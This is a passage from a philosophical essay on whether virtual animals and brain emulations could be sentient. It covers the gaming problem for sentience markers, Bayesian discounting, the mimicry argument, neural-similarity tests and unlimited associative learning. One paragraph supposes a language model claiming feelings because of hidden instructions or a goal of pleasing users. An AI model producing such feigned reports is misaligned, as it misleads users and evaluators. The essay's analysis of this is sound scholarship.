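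Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about NeuroAI, answered that no one has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He gives good technical reasons to be sceptical of the games. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensing to acting. The developer of the *Beat Saber* fly admitted that it had learned a single song and could not play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which made the fly's wiring irrelevant, much as in the sphinx. Mineault also lists what the matrix leaves out, including the strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

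These reasons show that the flies are not uploads, but they don't establish by themselves that the simulations aren't conscious. A month after he wrote, Minnick and colleagues had a connectome running in a full loop with a body, so the lack of a loop is no longer true of every virtual fly. A missing loop may not rule out experience anyway, since people have vivid experiences in dreams while almost cut off from their senses and muscles. The missing biological detail counts against consciousness only if consciousness depends on that detail, and nobody knows whether it does.

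Mineault's evidence supports his verdict only if he adds a claim about what experience requires. Barron and Klein's claim would be enough, since the simulations lack a working central complex and the needs of a body. The view that only a cortex can produce feelings would also be enough, but it implies that real flies have no feelings either. His verdict is probably right about every virtual fly so far, but it needs to be checked again whenever someone adds a missing part.

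Most of the game developers also skipped the most useful control, a scrambled connectome. It would help to know whether scrambling the wiring makes the simulated fly worse at *Doom* before asking whether it enjoys the game. Popular AI describes two research teams that compared the male fly's wiring with alternatives on artificial tasks. In one study the real wiring did better than scrambled versions on two tasks, and in the other it had no consistent advantage.

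## What do sentience markers prove in an agent trained to copy animals?

Suppose an engineer gave a virtual rat a body that can be injured and trained it on recordings of injured rats. It might then limp, guard the injured paw and learn where to find a simulated painkiller. These behaviours helped persuade reviewers to take pain in crabs and octopuses seriously, but nobody had trained those animals to show them.

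### The gaming problem

A list of markers covers only a few of the many effects of sentience. A system that isn't sentient can still reproduce those few because people regard them as markers. Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem.

Birch compares this to his experience managing a small charity's finances. When he looked for investment funds that excluded fossil fuels, he found that some had oil and gas companies among their largest holdings, because the companies had learned to satisfy the funds' criteria. Once that happens often enough, a perfect score can even be a bad sign, because a company that really cared about the environment would probably miss a few items on an imperfect list of criteria.

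This problem is severe for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing is full of descriptions of feelings and of evidence about which descriptions people believe. A model trained to continue text as a person would can therefore describe its feelings convincingly whether or not it has any, even if nobody intends to deceive. Birch imagines asking a model to write an advertisement for a soldering iron, and the model replying that it is anxious, miserable and tired of writing boring text. He would count this reply as slight evidence of sentience, but he thinks a hidden instruction, or a goal such as keeping users satisfied, would explain it better.

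Bodily markers have the same weakness. Engineers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that shows a pained expression when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot measures the pressure and looks up a matching expression, so its grimace is evidence only of pressure, even though a grimace is good evidence of pain in a person.

Scientists guard against misleading markers in animals by looking for many different ones, because sentience, unlike coincidence, would explain why they occur together. An octopus has no information about what researchers find convincing, so there is no obvious alternative explanation. In a language model, however, the training data could account for every marker at once. In Proposal 23 of *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch recommends discounting any marker that a system or its designer may have gamed.

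Andrews and Birch also consider a robot rat that behaves exactly like a real one and passes the same tests. They don't think we could conclude from this that the robot is sentient, except perhaps if it ran a neuron-by-neuron copy of a rat's brain. The same behaviour can count as evidence in a rat but not in a machine because it has a different origin in each.

### Persuasion and imitation

A robot pet might whimper because its makers rewarded it for keeping its owner attached to it, and whimpering worked. Aldarondo and colleagues instead rewarded their virtual rodent for matching the recorded movements of a real rat. Observers' reactions didn't affect the reward, and the network copied movements that nobody regards as signs of feeling just as closely as any others.

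These two kinds of agent need different tests. One could test the robot pet by looking for an effect of sentience that owners don't notice and that its training therefore never encouraged. This wouldn't work on the virtual rodent, because recordings of real rats contain even the obscure effects. A better test for the rodent is to put it in a situation that the recordings don't cover.

A designer can also game the list of markers with a network that only imitates, for example by training it on recordings of injured rats because wound-guarding is on the list.

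Imitation weakens the evidence for sentience even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a language model learned to behave as if in pain by imitating creatures in pain, whereas we don't suppose an animal learned it that way. A virtual rat trained to copy injured rats would also have learned its pain behavior by imitation.

The Ethics Blog (2025) draws a stronger conclusion, that behavioural and functional markers can't count as evidence of experience in any artificial system, because developers train these systems on human data to reflect human traits. This is too sweeping for artificial animals, some of which were trained without any human data. A marker that training did not supply can still be evidence.

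### The evidence in numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how much difference the training makes. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that we start out 10 per cent confident that an agent is sentient, or odds of 1 to 9. We then find a marker that is nine times as likely in a sentient agent as in one that feels nothing. Multiplying the odds by nine makes them even, so our confidence rises to 50 per cent.

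Now suppose the agent's training guaranteed that it would show the marker whether or not it was sentient. The marker is then equally likely in both cases, so we multiply the odds by one and stay at 10 per cent. Seeing the marker gives us no evidence for or against sentience.

In practice we may not know whether the training guaranteed a marker. Let *g* be the probability that it did. If it did not, let the marker appear in 90 per cent of sentient agents and 10 per cent of the others. The number by which we multiply the odds is then

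[*g* + (1 − *g*) × 0.9] / [*g* + (1 − *g*) × 0.1]

For three markers that are otherwise independent, but that the training would have guaranteed together, we replace 0.9 and 0.1 by their cubes. Starting from 10 per cent, the results are:

| Probability that training guaranteed the markers | Confidence after one marker | Confidence after three markers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 48% | 88% |
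| 10% | 35% | 45% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If we think there is a 10 per cent chance that the markers are gamed, three markers are weaker evidence than one marker we know isn't gamed. Adding more markers hardly helps, because the multiplier can never exceed 1/*g*, where *g* is the probability of gaming. At 10 per cent, our confidence can't rise above about 53 per cent, however many markers the agent shows.

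Training an agent on a whole rat's behaviour copies all the behavioural markers together, arranged as they are in a rat. This is a problem for one popular response to gaming, which is to require several kinds of evidence to agree. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes this as a way to reduce gaming, though it acknowledges that nobody has fully solved the problem. Its reason is that mimicking one kind of evidence doesn't automatically produce the others. That is reasonable if the kinds of evidence have independent sources, but behavioural markers copied together from a rat do not.

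### Wound-guarding inside and outside the recordings

Suppose two virtual rats each have damage sensors and a paw that can be injured. Engineers trained one on recordings that included injured rats, and it guards its paw when hurt. Given the numbers above, we should keep our estimate at 10 per cent.

The other rat learned only from healthy animals. When its paw is injured, it holds the paw off the floor and licks it, and it stops when the experimenters switch off its damage sensor, mimicking an anaesthetic. It can't have learned this from the reward for matching healthy rats, so we should be more confident that it is sentient.

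It should probably not rise to 50 per cent, though, because the guarding has other possible explanations. A damaged leg may simply be too weak to carry weight, so any controller that keeps the body upright will limp. Or the rat may lose reward whenever its paw gets worse, so reinforcement learning trains it to shield the paw. Paw-licking that brought no mechanical benefit and no reward would be harder to explain in these ways.

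New behaviour isn't enough by itself either. SCAMPER can move its virtual rat by sampling at random from what it learned. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* reports that when the researchers increased the randomness, the virtual rat's behaviour became more varied than the training recordings, and it wandered beyond the circular area that had confined the real rats. An agent that tries enough random combinations may eventually lift a paw. Guarding is much better evidence if it starts with the injury, protects the injured paw rather than another one, and ends when the injury heals.

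### The mimicry argument

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion in *AI and Consciousness* (2025), using butterflies as an analogy. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators that recognise their wing pattern avoid them. Viceroy butterflies have a similar pattern because it deters the same predators. Once you know this, you can't infer from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic. It may be, but you need separate evidence.

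In Schwitzgebel's terms, the viceroy is the mimic, the monarch is the model and the predator is the receiver. A consciousness mimic is a system that has a surface feature because, in its model, that feature reliably indicates consciousness to a receiver. Schwitzgebel counts early language models such as GPT-3 as consciousness mimics, since their developers trained them to produce text that people would read as meaningful. When such a language model writes fluently, the best explanation may be just that it is a good mimic.

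This argument doesn't depend on what a system is made of. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should assume that aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious, because humans would be implausibly lucky to be conscious if similar beings were not. They drop this assumption for systems designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness.

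Schwitzgebel's argument removes a reason to believe that a mimic is conscious, but it doesn't give a reason to believe that the mimic isn't conscious. Suppose you see a striped, horse-shaped animal in a zoo, and then learn that the keepers care only about pleasing naive visitors. You should be less sure that it is a zebra, since they may have painted a mule, but you haven't shown that it is a mule.

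The mimicry argument also doesn't apply to every AI system. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, improved by playing against itself. Its developers rewarded it for winning, not for looking like a Go player. Schwitzgebel doesn't call it a mimic, though few people think it is conscious.

Even some imitators fall outside the definition. If you copy someone's route across a stream to keep your feet dry, this is ordinary imitation, because no receiver is involved. The virtual rodent is also an ordinary imitator. Its builders wanted to study how brains control movement, and nobody's beliefs about its feelings explain its gait. An agent built to fool the judges of an embodied Turing test would be closer to a true mimic. The judges would be looking for signs of a real rat, not of consciousness, but a note in a later version of *AI and Consciousness* allows for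 this, as long as what they look for goes along with consciousness in the animal being copied.

The receiver seems less important for judging sentience than Schwitzgebel's definition makes it. A marker that training guarantees has the same value as evidence whether the training aimed to impress somebody or only to match a recording.

The later version also says that a mimic's behaviour may still be weak evidence of consciousness, if we take seriously the idea that the most likely way to mimic a conscious being well is to be conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that training produces a convincing copy 90 per cent of the time if the agent becomes sentient and 60 per cent of the time if it does not. If we start out 10 per cent confident that the agent is sentient, a convincing copy raises our confidence to about 14 per cent. Even that increase seems too large for the virtual rodent, which doesn't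 have to work out for itself what a rat would do next.

### Birch's exception for emulations

Birch writes that the gaming problem "does not arise at all" for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animal brains. An emulation's behaviour is supposed to come from copying the animal's neurons, not the animal's behaviour. If an emulated mouse showed the same markers as a living mouse, Birch would take them at face value.

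In 2014 OpenWorm, a project to emulate the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, put an early version of its emulation in control of a Lego robot. Stimulating the robot's nose stopped it from moving forward, and stimulating its food sensor made it advance, although nobody had programmed it to do either.

The exception makes sense if measurements of the brain supply everything the emulation needs. So far they don't, as Birch says of the worm's connectome. Modellers have to estimate the missing values. If they do this by adjusting the values until the simulation behaves like the animal, they are again using behaviour as a training target.

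How much this matters depends on how many numbers they adjust and which behaviours they use. Shiu and colleagues tuned a single number in their model of the fly brain, and tuning it could hardly have guaranteed all the predictions that came true in living flies.

Associative learning is harder to count as evidence of sentience in the simulated fly of Minnick and colleagues, because the researchers added it and then adjusted it until it worked as it does in a real fly. With enough adjustable connections, a modeller can even make a worm's wiring drive a fly's walk, as the digital sphinx showed.

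Fitting can also hide missing biology. A real worm steers towards a smell partly through calculations inside a single neuron. One part of the neuron's axon, its output fibre, tracks the head's position as it swings from side to side, while another part tracks the strength of the smell. A simulation that treats each neuron as a simple unit can't do this. If modellers adjust its connections until the simulated worm steers correctly, it will be steering in some other way, and its behaviour will no longer reveal that anything is missing.

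Birch's exception therefore holds for an emulation whose parameters all come from measurements of neurons. For a fitted emulation, it holds only for behaviours that the fitting did not use or indirectly guarantee. If modellers fitted an emulated mouse only to walking, and it then learned to take a painkiller when injured, that would be impressive evidence of sentience.

We also have some reason to think an accurate emulation is sentient before anyone tests its behaviour, because it has the same functional organisation as an animal we already believe to be sentient. Its behaviour is then mainly useful for checking that the emulation is accurate. Modellers lose that check if they fit the emulation to the animal's whole range of behaviour.

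### Keeping markers out of training

A simple remedy is to withhold some markers from training and see whether they appear anyway. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a similar test for AI systems that talk. They would keep the system away from human writing about ideas such as an afterlife or swapping bodies, then ask it about those ideas, which they think conscious beings grasp much more easily. Birch objects that language models need far more text than anyone could vet, so withholding the unvetted text would destroy their abilities.

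This remedy suits artificial animals much better. The virtual rodent learned from about 70 minutes of movement, all of which one person could check in a morning. Careful checking is worthwhile because, as the table shows, reducing the suspicion of gaming from 10 to 1 per cent raises our confidence from 45 to 88 per cent with three markers.

Withholding markers from the training data conflicts with the embodied Turing test. An artificial rat may need to learn from recordings of sick and injured rats to be indistinguishable from a real rat in sickness and injury, but the markers in those recordings then become useless as evidence of sentience. Developers could test the agent for markers before adding these recordings, or keep a copy of the agent that never learned from them.

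They would also have to keep general-purpose language models out of the controller. These models can now operate simulated robots, but a virtual rat controlled by one would have access to nearly everything people have written about pain. Birch thinks the gaming problem is just as serious in a robot that doesn't speak if the system controlling it was trained on human material.

A more drastic remedy is to use no animal data at all. The virtual rat of Merel and colleagues learned its four tasks without any recordings to copy, and it moved unnaturally as a result. That is a serious drawback for passing the embodied Turing test but only a small one for detecting sentience, because a rat can guard its paw even if it moves clumsily.

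Many artificial animals will combine imitation with other training. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say their argument doesn't apply to AI that isn't built on mimicry, and they call mimics that start to evolve independently of their models an intermediate case. SCAMPER's foraging rat could count as one, since it learned how to move from recordings and where to go from a reward for finding treats. If it limped like a real rat, that might be imitation, but the recordings would be a poor explanation for it giving up a treat to avoid a danger.

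However, the reward might be a good explanation, because a designer can produce markers without any animal data. An agent penalised for putting pressure on a damaged paw will learn to guard it. A designer can program trace conditioning, such as learning to blink a moment after a tone, in only a few lines of code. So we need to know whether the designer rewarded the marker or built it in, as well as whether the agent has seen an animal.

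Birch describes a hypothetical case that would avoid both problems. Simulated insects evolve for thousands of generations in a realistic virtual world, and begin to tend their wounds, avoid places where they were hurt and weigh dangers against rewards. They have never encountered a real insect, and nobody selected them for showing markers. Birch would treat them as sentience candidates. The research he cites is far simpler. In one study, each simulated robot had a network of 410 neurons whose connections evolved over generations but stayed fixed during the robot's lifetime, so no individual could learn.

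### Looking inside the agent

Birch's own remedy for gaming, Proposal 24, is to look for what he calls deep computational markers. These are ways of processing information that are important according to a theory of consciousness, and they underlie the behaviour that an agent can copy.

Global workspace theory is one source of such markers. It holds that specialised systems for sensing, moving, evaluating and remembering compete to place information in a central workspace, which broadcasts it back to all of them. Another is the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring, which requires a second system that sorts sensory signals into reliable information about the present world, things the brain has generated itself, and noise. Birch would regard an AI system as a sentience candidate if it had learned to do either of these things without anyone designing it to.

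This is a promising remedy for agents trained by imitation. Rewarding an agent for moving like a rat doesn't directly reward it for having a workspace, so we would learn something from finding one, because the training didn't guarantee it. Researchers can also examine a virtual rat more easily than a large language model. Merel and colleagues, for example, disabled parts of their virtual rat's network.

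But even experts who know a system's design can disagree about what they find in it. Researchers at the company Araya argued that Perceiver, a network DeepMind developed in 2021, contains a minimal global workspace. A group of scientists and philosophers, including Birch, examined this claim and were sceptical, partly because Perceiver doesn't broadcast information back to the modules that supply it.

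The theories may also set too low a standard. Birch's group found no obvious technical barrier to building a minimal workspace, which could be a very simple program with no body and little intelligence. Birch finds it hard to believe that such a program would be a sentience candidate, but he acknowledges that workspace theory suggests it would be. Perceptual reality monitoring covers only perception, and Birch says that sentience would also require the system to evaluate things as good or bad and to monitor those evaluations in a similar way.

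Both theories rest mainly on evidence from humans, and that evidence can't show which features of human consciousness other conscious minds could lack. Andrews and Birch therefore recommend studying a wider range of animals. If vertebrates, octopuses and insects evolved sentience separately, a kind of computation found in all three would be a better marker of sentience in an artificial rat than one known only from humans.

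## Does a match with neural recordings count as evidence of experience?

Aldarondo and colleagues rewarded their virtual rodent for moving like a rat, not for matching what happens inside a rat's brain. Any resemblance between the network's activity and the brain's was therefore not a training target, so it is less open to the gaming problem than a copied limp would be. But a similarity in how two systems control a body may have nothing to do with feeling.

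### Predicting a neuron's firing

An encoding model predicts how often a neuron fires from some other set of numbers, such as the angles of a rat's joints or the activity of an artificial network. Aldarondo and colleagues divided their recordings into intervals of 20 milliseconds and calculated the expected number of spikes in each one as

*λ* = exp(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

The *x*s are the numbers used for the prediction, *b* sets the neuron's background rate, and the *w*s are weights that the researchers fit to the recordings. If a weight is 0.7, raising its *x* by one unit doubles the expected number of spikes, since exp(0.7) is about 2.

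The researchers fitted the weights on one part of the data and tested the predictions on another. They did this separately for each layer of the network and for each measurement of the rat's body, such as its joint angles, the speed of its joints and the forces on them. They could then see which of these best predicted a given neuron's activity.

### Comparing patterns of activity

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without pairing up their parts. Suppose we record two neurons in a rat and three units in a network during three kinds of behaviour, and get these invented averages:

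| Behaviour | Rat's two neurons | Network's three units |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rearing | 5, 14 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Grooming | 14, 5 | 6, −2, 3 |

We can't subtract one column from the other, but we can measure how far apart two behaviours are within each column. Between walking and rearing, the rat's neurons change by 3 and 4, a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The network's units change by 1, 2 and 2, a distance of 3. Doing this for every pair gives a matrix for each system. Here the rat's distance comes first in each cell and the network's second:

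| | Walking | Rearing | Grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0 / 0 | 5 / 3 | 13 / 7 |
| Rearing | 5 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 12.7 / 6.5 |
| Grooming | 13 / 7 | 12.7 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 |

The last step is to correlate the two sets of distances, (5, 13, 12.7) and (3, 7, 6.5). The correlation is above 0.99 because, in both systems, activity during walking is similar to activity during rearing, while activity during grooming is very different from either. Real analyses use many more behaviours and correct the distances for noise.

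### What matched in the rats' brains

The recordings came from the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, and the motor cortex, on its surface. Both regions help control movement, and the team recorded each in three rats. The 2024 paper reported 1,249 neurons in the striatum and 843 in the motor cortex. The team later found a bug that had made their software discard good neurons. *Author Correction* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025) raised the numbers to 2,654 and 1,177 and left the conclusions unchanged.

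Posture predicted the neurons' firing better than any other measurement of the rats' movements. The network's activity predicted it better than posture did in both regions, and the best predictor was the first layer of the decoder, which combines the movement to be copied with the state of the body. The network outperformed the other measurements even though they came from the rat itself, while the virtual body strayed slightly from the real rat's movements.

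Representational similarity analysis gave the same result, and networks that imitated rats better also had matrices more like those from the rats' brains.

The researchers also tested whether the match depended on having the right body. Besides the networks for lighter and heavier bodies, they trained some to control bodies of normal mass with an unusually light or heavy head. These networks had to produce the same movements with different forces. Many of them predicted the rats' neurons less well, and their matrices sometimes matched less well too. This is good evidence that the match comes partly from learning the physics of a rat's body.

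Aldarondo and colleagues say that their results are "consistent with" the two regions helping to compute inverse dynamics, the forces that a movement needs, but they allow that the same activity might serve another purpose, such as learning. They cite a 2015 study by Kawai and colleagues, which found that rats need their motor cortex to learn a motor skill but not to carry it out afterwards. So activity in the motor cortex can match a controller's activity even when the rat could manage the movement without it.

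### The NeuroAI Turing Test

These results show that the network predicts neural activity better than other models do, but not whether it resembles a rat as closely as another rat would. Feather and colleagues propose the NeuroAI Turing Test to settle such questions. It requires a model's internal activity to be as similar to an animal's as one animal's is to another's.

Let *M* be some measure of the distance between two sets of recordings, *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ the recordings from two animals, and *X*ₘ the activity of the model under the same conditions. The researcher collects two sets of distances:

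- between animals: *M*(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ) for every pair;
- between the model and the animals: *M*(*X*ₘ, *X*ᵢ) for every animal.

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A complete model of an animal must also pass a test of its behaviour.

Researchers can judge a model's score by comparing it with the similarity between animals. A similarity of 0.6 is high when two rats reach only 0.65. According to Feather and colleagues, some models already reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between animals in the mouse's visual cortex and in a region that macaques use to recognise objects. Models fall far short in the macaque's dorsomedial frontal cortex, which researchers recorded during a task that involved predicting how a scene would unfold.

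One weakness is that a model can pass because there are too few data. With three rats, there are three distances between rats and three between the model and the rats. The model does worst if all three of its distances are larger than all three distances between rats. Six distances can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so a rank-based test gives this result a probability of 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. Under the definition, a model fails only if the probability is below the chosen threshold. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, no model could fail this part of the test, and the outcome would depend on the looser condition about larger distances. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that poor data make the test too easy, and they recommend collecting more.

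The test also depends on how freely the researcher may transform one set of recordings to fit another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes using the strictest kind of transformation that works between real animals, and applying it in both directions. This rule is sensible because a huge network might contain everything in a rat's motor cortex along with much else. It would then predict the rat's neurons well, but the rat's neurons would not predict the network. The rule can be very strict for some animals. For a virtual zebrafish, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) matched each recorded cell to a single artificial unit.

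A fair version of the test looks possible for the virtual rodent's two regions. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* reports that activity in the motor cortex follows similar patterns in different animals doing the same task, as does activity in the dorsolateral striatum in mice.

### What a high score can hide

Feather and colleagues are right that behaviour doesn't fix what happens inside. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for a simple network that multiplies its input *x* by one matrix of weights and then by another:

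*y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

If we replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, where *Q* is any invertible matrix, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same, but the activity in the middle changes from *W*₁*x* to *QW*₁*x*. This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues found a network that does its job perfectly while its internal activity, plotted as points, forms the shape of an elephant. We therefore learn something from a match with neural recordings that we would not learn from a match in behaviour.

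However, a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two systems work in the same way. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) describes two systems that transform pictures by different formulas, one based on the distance between pictures and the other on the angle between them. The systems' matrices are highly correlated on an invented set of birds and bicycles, but the correlation is low on dogs and aeroplanes. An experimenter who tested only the birds and bicycles would have found that the systems looked alike.

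Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed some of them to divide their units into specialists for each digit. Both kinds of network were right about 98.5 per cent of the time, and they scored almost the same on representational similarity analysis (0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones). On a measure of how the units are organised, the specialised networks scored only 0.502, against 0.958 for the ordinary ones. The specialised networks were also worse at recognising blurred digits.

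The most worrying result for anyone interested in feelings comes from Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They adjusted random noise until it scored close to 1 for similarity to neural recordings from monkeys. With some measures, the adjusted noise still lacked information about the monkeys' task that the real recordings contained. Scores on these measures depend mostly on matching the largest changes in activity, and the missing information was in smaller ones. Most of the activity in a motor region presumably concerns movement. If hunger or pain accounted for 2 per cent of the variation there, a model with no trace of either could match the other 98 per cent and score very well.

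The same experiment shows how easily developers could game neural similarity if they made it a target. Feather and colleagues reply that researchers use many measures, and that scores have levelled off or even fallen. This is reassuring about models trained without neural recordings, but not about an artificial rat trained to match them, because its training would guarantee the match.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer a stronger defence of similarity scores in *Contravariance Theory*. They prove that if two networks solve a hard enough task with as few units as possible, a loose match between neighbouring layers forces the individual units to match as well. The intuition is that few small networks can solve a hard task, so two that do will probably resemble each other. If so, the choice of similarity measure matters much less.

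The theorem is hard to apply to the virtual rodent because nobody looked for the smallest network that could do the job, and it isn't clear that a rat's motor cortex is minimal either. Even where the theorem holds, two systems converge because they solve the same task. The virtual rodent's task is to find the forces that produce a movement, so we would expect it to solve that problem as a rat does, but this gives us no reason to expect it to have a rat's moods.

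### From a match to experience

Like any marker, a match with neural recordings is evidence of sentience only if it is more likely in a sentient agent than in one that isn't. Any network that learns to control a rat's body well should come to resemble the parts of a rat's brain that control it, and the experiments on body mass support this explanation. The explanation works equally well whether or not the network feels anything, so the match should hardly change our estimate of how likely the network is to be sentient.

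The match may also be a statistical correlation that doesn't show the same causes at work in both systems. A rat's neurons help produce a movement, cameras record it, and the network receives the recording, so activity in the brain and the network will be correlated because both are related to the same movement. Aldarondo and colleagues partly dealt with this by showing that the network predicts neural activity better than the movement does. But they also point out that the network computes a complicated function of the movement, and that some combination of measurements should in principle predict the neural activity equally well.

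Suppose a rat rears up on Monday because it is hungry and on Tuesday because something has frightened it, and the two movements are identical. The virtual rodent receives the same input both times, so its activity will be the same apart from noise. The network therefore cannot reproduce any difference between the rat's brain activity on the two days, and that difference is where we would look for hunger and fear.

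Another reason for doubt is that people are unaware of much of their own motor control. When you reach for a cup, you are aware of the cup and perhaps of your arm, but not of the torques at your shoulder and elbow. People often correct their balance before they notice they have slipped. If the human brain computes inverse dynamics without our being aware of it, finding the same computation in a machine is poor evidence that the machine is aware of anything.

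The main theories of consciousness also emphasise regions other than those recorded. Global workspace theory stresses wide communication between regions, especially in the frontal and parietal cortex, and Merker's account concerns the midbrain. The motor cortex is part of the neocortex, which some people think sentience requires. However, a stroke that destroys the motor cortex on one side typically leaves a person weak or paralysed on the other side of the body but still able to suffer. The dorsolateral striatum is important for habits and skilled movement, whereas the neighbouring ventral striatum is more closely linked to reward.

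### Functionalists and biological naturalists

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that makes an animal protect the wound, avoid the place where it was hurt and look for relief. The material doesn't matter, so a functionalist has to take neural matches seriously. If an artificial rat's states were related to one another, to injury and to behaviour in the same way as those of a real rat in pain, a functionalist would conclude that it was in pain too.

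The virtual rodent's match is a long way from that. Some functionalists think only the broad role matters, which here is controlling muscles. Others think much finer detail matters, perhaps down to single neurons, and a correlation between a network layer and a brain region doesn't establish a match that fine. Neither group has much reason to think the virtual rodent feels anything, but both would change their minds if the match extended far enough.

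Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on living tissue, for instance on the way cells use energy to keep themselves alive. For them, a simulation whose activity matches a brain's is an accurate description of the brain, but even a perfect match would leave out what produces experience. A biological naturalist might worry more about living neurons in a dish than about a simulated rat that passed every version of the NeuroAI Turing Test.

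The two sides agree about the recordings, so more recordings of the same kind won't settle the dispute. They disagree about how confident a match could make us that a simulated rat is sentient. Someone who gives biological naturalism a 40 per cent chance of being true can't become more than 60 per cent confident that the rat is sentient, however good the match, unless they also come to think biological naturalism is less likely. A simulated rat could still be a sentience candidate, since that requires much less than 60 per cent confidence.

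### Recordings that would tell us more

Experimenters could record neural activity in rats making the same movement when hungry and when fed, or when injured with and without a painkiller. They would also need an artificial rat with an energy store and a body that can be injured. If its developers had not trained it on neural recordings, and its internal activity still differed between hunger and fullness as a real rat's does, the two would match in how they respond to a need, not just in how they produce a movement.

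Researchers should also record from other regions. The anterior cingulate cortex and the insula contribute to the unpleasantness of pain in people, and the midbrain matters if Merker is right. To test for a global workspace, they would have to record many regions at once and see whether information that enters one spreads to the rest.

Interventions would be more informative than any recording. Surgeons sometimes destroy part of the anterior cingulate cortex to treat severe chronic pain, and some patients say afterwards that the pain is still there but bothers them less. An experimenter could temporarily silence this region in an injured rat. In an injured artificial rat, the experimenter could hold the units that best match the region at their average activity, as Merel and colleagues did with parts of their earlier virtual rat. Suppose both rats still pulled the paw away from a pinch but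 stopped choosing the chamber where they had received a painkiller. The matched units would then play the same role as the brain region, and that role would be close to what makes pain matter to an animal. If the artificial rat only began to stumble, the match would have reflected movement instead.

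## Would animal-level agents need open-ended associative learning?

An injured rat can choose the chamber where it received a painkiller only if it has learned which chamber that was. The virtual rodent could not learn this, even if engineers gave it an injury, because its network stops learning when training ends. Simona Ginsburg, of the Open University of Israel, and Eva Jablonka, of Tel Aviv University, theorize that experience itself evolved together with an open-ended ability to learn, which they call unlimited associative learning.

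Ginsburg and Jablonka call associative learning, such as linking a sound with food, unlimited if an animal is capable of more associations than it could form in its lifetime.

### A method borrowed from the study of life's origins

Biologists disagree about what life is, but they can still study how it began. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti listed capacities that together are enough to make something alive, such as metabolism, a boundary and reproduction. He looked for a single property that requires all of them and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on endlessly many kinds of variation, as DNA does.

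Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, apply the same method to experience. They call the property they are looking for a transition marker, because an animal that has it must already have completed the evolutionary transition. Human language would technically qualify, but it would only tell us that consciousness is at least as old as modern humans, which nobody doubts. They wanted the simplest ability that still requires every hallmark of consciousness. They list eight hallmarks and argue that unlimited associative learning needs them all:

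| Hallmark | Why the learning needs it |
|---|---|
| Information available throughout the system | To combine what different senses detect |
| Binding of features into whole objects | To treat a combination of features as one thing |
| Selective attention | To pick that thing out from its background |
| Representation of the world and the body | To store what goes with what |
| Integration over time | To learn chains of associations |
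| A system for evaluating things | To learn from reward and punishment |
| Agency and a body | To select actions and learn from their results |
| A distinction between self and other | To separate the effects of one's own actions from other events |

The list is long so that people with very different theories of consciousness can agree that a living creature with all eight hallmarks is conscious, even if some of them think far less would be enough. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka gave an earlier version with seven features in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (2016), and called them individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The 2020 version no longer claims that any of the hallmarks is necessary.

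According to the theory, any animal capable of open-ended associative learning is conscious, but an animal without this marker may be conscious too. Newborn babies can't yet learn in this way, but Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, still count them as conscious because they are born with a working brain architecture that evolved for such learning.

### The components

Unlimited associative learning combines several abilities:

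- **Learning about new compound stimuli.** A rat learns that an unfamiliar light together with an unfamiliar smell means food, although neither means food alone.
- **Second-order conditioning.** Once a tone predicts food, the rat also learns to respond to a light that comes before the tone, though the light has never come with food.
- **Trace conditioning.** A rat learns that a tone predicts a shock that arrives only after the tone has stopped.
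- **Revaluation.** A rat that presses a lever for sugar water soon stops pressing once sugar water has made it ill.

Compound learning takes more than adding up the parts. Suppose that a light alone and a smell alone each come with a shock, but the two together come with food. A rat that simply added values would have to give each part a negative value, say −1, and so would score the combination at −2 and avoid it. It needs something that responds only to the combination and has a value of its own:

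*V* = −1 × light − 1 × smell + 3 × (light and smell together)

The light and the smell now score −1 each, and the combination scores +1. According to Bronfman and colleagues, nobody had shown as of 2016 that the worm *C. elegans* could learn a compound as a whole. The sea slug *Aplysia* could only change the strength of associations between stimuli that already triggered its reflexes.

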